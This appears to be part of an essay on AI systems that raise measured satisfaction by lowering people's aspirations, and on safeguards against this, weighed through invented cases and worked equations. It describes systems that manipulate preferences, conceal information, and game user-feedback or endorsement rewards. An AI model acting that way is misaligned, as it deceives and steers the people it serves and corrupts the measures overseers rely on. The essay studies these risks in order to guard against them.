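Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that any system people use for long will change what they want. They expect ParetoUD to recommend inaction in most real situations, so they would instead let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within limits. The system must not set people's short-term wants against their deeper values, leave them with serious regrets, shift their preferences too far or too fast, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open. Kanwal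 and Tran give formulas for most of these limits but do not set the permitted amounts, and they have not tested the scheme.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, examine the danger that a system holds people to values they would otherwise outgrow. They simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant, in a world where the values that suit people's circumstances keep changing. The assistant's picture of its user is always slightly out of date, and it pulls the user back towards that picture. In the simplest version of the model, a person trails behind the changing world by

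*lag = speed of change × (α + λ) / (λw)*

where *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *λ* is how fast it updates its picture and *w* is how fast the person adapts unaided. With the standard settings of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, the person is 40 steps behind. Without the pull, the lag would be 20 steps. If the assistant never updated its picture, the person would move only a third as fast as the world and fall further behind for ever.

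This is a warning against steering people by their old aspirations indefinitely. But the model assumes that people do better when their values fit their circumstances, so a family in a town growing poorer would count as a success if it quickly learned to want less. Sen distrusted this kind of contentment. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical claims and that resisting social change may sometimes be a moral necessity.

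### Four cases for testing a safeguard

The practical proposals are easier to judge against particular cases. In each of these invented ones, aspirations fall and satisfaction rises.

A district stops publishing wages and hospital waiting times in neighbouring towns so that its residents won't find out how much better others live. Sami, 16, believes one in three boys at his football academy will turn professional. A counsellor shows him the true figure is one in a hundred, and he begins training as an electrician. A city bans billboards for luxury cars, and some residents stop wanting the cars. Ruth has permanently lost the use of her legs, and a therapist helps her stop judging each day by whether she is closer to walking.

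A good safeguard would stop the concealment but still allow the help that Sami and Ruth received. The billboards are more debatable, because people disagree about whether a city should discourage such wants at all.

### Adding health, income and freedom

Under the simplest proposal, the system gets credit for higher satisfaction only if health, income and freedom have not fallen. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) offers a broader version, which would value an action by how much it adds to people's lasting ability to live well, compared with what would have happened otherwise. She also sets critical thresholds, and gains elsewhere cannot offset a fall below them. The thresholds make her approach stricter than a weighted average, in which enough extra contentment could make up for worse health. Her theory is conceptual, and she leaves the measurement for later.

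Pairing the measures eventually detects visible damage, such as the lower earnings of a girl whom a campaign persuaded to leave school. But a system that changes only what people want would pass, because their conditions stay the same. The district's messages, for example, would raise satisfaction by 0.114 points without changing anyone's income. A stricter rule that required conditions to improve would block the messages, but it would also deny credit for Ruth's therapy, which cannot restore her legs.

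The choice of measures also matters. *The Two Genie Game* (2026) tells of villagers who ask a genie to value honesty above all. The genie refuses dishonest wishes but grants a greedy one. The wisher leaves satisfied, but the wish slowly harms the rest of the village in a part of life the genie never learned to consider. Similarly, a district that measured freedom by voting rights would overlook residents' loss of information about other towns. A longer list, such as Nussbaum's, would catch more but leave officials with more to decide.

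### Scoring by original aspirations

Another proposal is to calculate satisfaction as if people still had the aspirations they started with. In the satisfaction equation,

*change in S = β ×* change in ln(income) *− γ ×* change in ln(aspiration)

If the starting aspiration is used at both dates, the last term is zero:

*change in fixed score = β ×* change in ln(income)

The system then can't raise its score by lowering aspirations, and it isn't penalized for raising them. The table uses the same invented weights as before, 1 and 0.6, and is based on the assumption that Sami's and Ruth's hopes can be expressed as amounts of income.

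| What happens | Ordinary score | Fixed score |
|---|---|---|
| Messages lower an aspiration from 110 to 100 | +0.06 | 0 |
| A course raises income from 100 to 150 and aspiration from 100 to 250 | −0.14 | +0.41 |
| Sami's aspiration falls from 400 to 150, and his income rises from 100 to 130 | +0.85 | +0.26 |
| Ruth's aspiration falls from 200 to 120, and her income stays the same | +0.31 | 0 |

A system judged by the fixed score gains nothing from concealment, and it gets credit for the training course it would have closed under the ordinary score. Sami's counsellor still earns some credit, because better information led Sami to a better income. Ruth's therapist earns none, so a system with a limited budget would never pay for the therapy.

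A fixed aspiration is a constant in the equation, so it doesn't affect which action scores best. The system raises incomes whatever people hoped for. Original aspirations affect its choices only if people have several goals that compete for money, and then it has the same faults as initial reward. Following Ruth's first hopes, it would spend money on treatments that cannot work. It would give no weight to curing Rosa's anaemia, because she had never heard of a treatment and so didn't have a cure among her original goals.

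A compromise gives credit for some changes in aspiration and ignores the rest:

*credited change = β ×* change in ln(income) *− γe ×* change in ln(aspiration)

The system gets full credit for the change in aspiration when *e* is 1 and none when *e* is 0, so someone must decide which changes deserve credit.

### Asking for informed endorsement

One safeguard sets *e* at 1 only if the person accepts the change after learning the relevant facts and how the system influenced her. This rule resembles Sumner's two conditions for trusting a person's happiness. It works well against concealment because applying it requires telling residents what the district hid.

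Sami would probably pass, because Carroll and colleagues suggest that a change of belief need not count as a change of preference, and Sami may want a good career as much as before while expecting to reach it by a different route. A designer could evaluate every outcome as people would with correct beliefs, but would have to decide which beliefs are correct. This is easy for football statistics but harder for a new business's chance of success.

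Kanwal and Tran's limit on factual error partly substitutes for endorsement, but it doesn't catch continued concealment. Their formula requires a person's expected error tomorrow to be no greater than her error today. A resident who has never known what people earn in the next town will be no more mistaken tomorrow if the district keeps hiding it. To catch this, the formula would have to compare her error with what it would have been if the district had published the figures.

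The timing of the question is also a problem. Soon after her injury, Ruth might refuse any help that involved giving up hope of walking. A year later she might be grateful for it, but someone might also be grateful after the system had talked her out of a goal she could have reached. Kanwal and Tran measure regret by a person's final preferences, so their test on its own would reward a system for making people approve of what it did, which is one reason they combine it with a limit on influence. Another solution is to ask Ruth beforehand whether she wants to talk to a therapist about her future, without asking her to agree in advance to any conclusion.

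A system that gets credit for people's endorsements will also act to obtain them. Participants in the persuasion experiments rarely noticed when facts were invented, so someone independent of the system should explain the facts and record each person's answer.

### Limiting the shift

Kanwal and Tran propose comparing a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, such as no intervention. They would limit both the sum of the differences over time and the change in any one step. Keeping someone's aspirations 5% below the baseline for ten years would add ten times as much to the sum as doing so for one year. The limits apply whatever method the system uses, so a designer doesn't have to foresee every method.

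Small shifts in aspirations can still raise satisfaction more than grants that cost the same. Suppose a district may lower aspirations by up to 5%. At 600,000 for each 10% step, using the whole allowance costs about 320,000 and raises satisfaction by 0.031 points. Spending the same amount on grants would add 0.026 points at first and 0.011 once aspirations had caught up. The system would therefore spend up to the limit on messages before funding any grants.

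The limit is also hardest on the people who most need to revise their plans. Sami's aspiration fell by more than 60%, so a counsellor who could lower it by only 5% a year would have to leave him misinformed until well after his hopes of a football career had failed.

What counts as influence depends on the baseline. If the district had never published wages in other towns, secrecy would be the baseline and use up none of the allowance. A billboard ban counts as influence if the baseline is a city with billboards, but if the baseline is a city without them, putting them up counts instead. Kanwal and Tran suggest choosing the baseline to suit the setting, so an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. They admit that "no intervention" is a poor baseline where existing preferences reflect harm such as discrimination.

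### Independent surveys and comparison groups

A statistics office could check how a system affects people's aspirations by keeping some randomly chosen households out of its reach and asking both groups each year what income, home and education they consider good enough. The system's operator would have no part in the survey. Anderson and colleagues propose a related check for chatbots, in which companies repeat well-being tests after every major update to see whether the model has become more flattering or more discouraging.

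Companies already use comparison groups, but often to measure approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports live tests in which training on users' reactions increased positive feedback but also created ways to game it. An audit of aspirations would need to measure something the system is not rewarded for changing.

It would also need many respondents. Suppose about two-thirds of households name an amount between 60% and 165% of the typical one. For an 80% chance of detecting a 5% fall in aspirations at the usual significance level, the office would need about 1,600 households in each group. For a 2% fall it would need almost 10,000 in each, twice as many as the whole district could supply. Interviewing the same households before and after would reduce these numbers.

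Comparison households are no safeguard when the system affects everybody. If the district hides wages from everyone, both groups stay equally ignorant and their aspirations stay equally low. A billboard ban would likewise keep aspirations low in both groups. In either case, the office would have to compare the district with other districts, which may differ in many ways.

The wording of the questions could also distort the audit. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which changing the question significantly altered the preferences people expressed, though not in the direction the researchers had intended. The office should therefore settle the wording in advance and keep it, perhaps adding vignettes to detect changes in how people use the scale. Even a perfect survey would show only that aspirations had fallen, so its averages would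 not distinguish Ruth from a student whom a chatbot had wrongly discouraged.

### Results for the four cases

| Safeguard | Concealing how others live | Correcting Sami's odds | Banning status advertising | Helping Ruth accept her disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fall in health, income or freedom | Allows it, unless freedom includes access to information | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
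| Original aspirations | Removes the reward | Rewards only his better income | Removes the reward | Removes the reward |
| Informed endorsement | Stops it | Allows it if he accepts the facts | Unworkable person by person | Allows it, but the timing matters |
| Limit on the shift | Allows small effects, or any effect if secrecy is the baseline | May stop it | Depends on the baseline | May stop it |
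| Independent survey | Misses it without data from other places | Detects the change but can't judge it | Misses it without data from other places | Detects the change but can't judge it |

Informed endorsement comes closest to the right results, but it takes the most resources to carry out and is the easiest for a persuasive system to corrupt. Scoring by original aspirations takes few resources and is hard to cheat, but its main drawback is that it neglects people like Ruth. A government could reduce this neglect by paying for rehabilitation from a separate budget outside the system's control. The system would then have no reason to provide therapy, but Ruth would not depend on it for that.

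### The case for believing people

All these safeguards let somebody decide that a rise in satisfaction doesn't count. If Ruth rates her life at 8 and an official records a 5 because her standards have fallen, the official has replaced her idea of a good life with his own. In the Latin American surveys that Graham studied, people who had difficulty moving about were almost as satisfied as others. Someone who dismissed their answers as adaptation might spend money on cures they had not asked for and neglect the ramps they had. Daniel left his career as a pharmacist for a quieter life in a village, and a score based on income, or on what he wanted at 25, would record the move as a loss.

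*Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that describing a rule as a matter of safety makes it easy to forget that its designers made a value judgement. A "limit on preference drift" sounds technical, but whoever picks the baseline decides whether advertising or its absence counts as normal.

Taking every rating at face value is not neutral either. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) warns that a system that follows adaptive preferences may perpetuate entrenched discrimination. Ruan notes that a system may also become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create.

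The objection is weaker if officials separate what they believe about a person from what they reward a system for. A hotel can refuse to pay receptionists a bonus for reviews they coached guests to write without accusing the guests of lying. Similarly, officials can refuse to reward the system for raising Ruth's score to 8 without telling her that she is less happy than she thinks, and the published statistics can still include the 8 as her own judgement.

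But rewards also determine where money goes. If a system isn't rewarded for helping people come to terms with loss, it will offer less of that help, even to people who want it. A designer who chooses that rule to avoid manipulation has still decided that Ruth's kind of improvement matters less than a rise in income.

### Who decides, and with whose consent

When advice is for one person, that person is the obvious one to decide. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose whether an assistant carries out requests, thinks problems through with them or challenges them as a coach would. The company would have to disclose what each mode is designed to achieve. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it or switch modes. Anderson and colleagues offer these choices in reply to the charge of paternalism, but concede that defaults and labels can still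 steer people.

Meaningful disclosure would have to cover the incentive as well as the method. Sami should know whether his careers chatbot gets a higher score when students report being satisfied. If it does, he might give less weight to its advice to aim lower. He should also be able to see the figures behind that advice and take them to a teacher.

People can change their minds after giving consent. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If she has a right to overrule the assistant, her later request takes priority, even though she made the earlier one to guard against this. One workable rule would let her cancel the arrangement at any time, with a day's delay before the change takes effect.

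Consent is also the difference between having information concealed from you and choosing not to look at it. A woman may ask an app to hide her former classmates' salaries because comparing herself with them makes her miserable. She knows the information exists and can look at it whenever she likes, a choice the district's residents did not have.

People cannot each consent to a measure that reaches everyone at once. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) considers whether an AI system should serve only its user or also the other people its actions affect, and concludes that there must at least be limits on what users can do to others. A billboard ban affects advertisers, drivers and passers-by, and an elected council can debate it in public and repeal it later. A council could not properly authorise concealment in this way, because voters would not have the information they needed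 to object.

Consulting residents also has weaknesses. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) reports that when researchers invite people to describe their values freely, many give slogans such as "Family Values", which may show group loyalty more than a view on the question. Open invitations also attract lobbying. A council would learn more by asking residents whether it may send them messages encouraging them to want less, and what it should publish about the results.

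Even a clear answer means little if people don't know what else they could have. Before their meetings, the women Nussbaum described in Andhra Pradesh might have agreed to leave their water supply as it was. A council should therefore publish the comparisons before holding the consultation. Children cannot give this kind of consent, and their parents may have low expectations of their own. A district could prevent the system from discouraging further schooling and leave such advice to a teacher who knows the child. In the French trial, principals similarly met with pupils about their plans.
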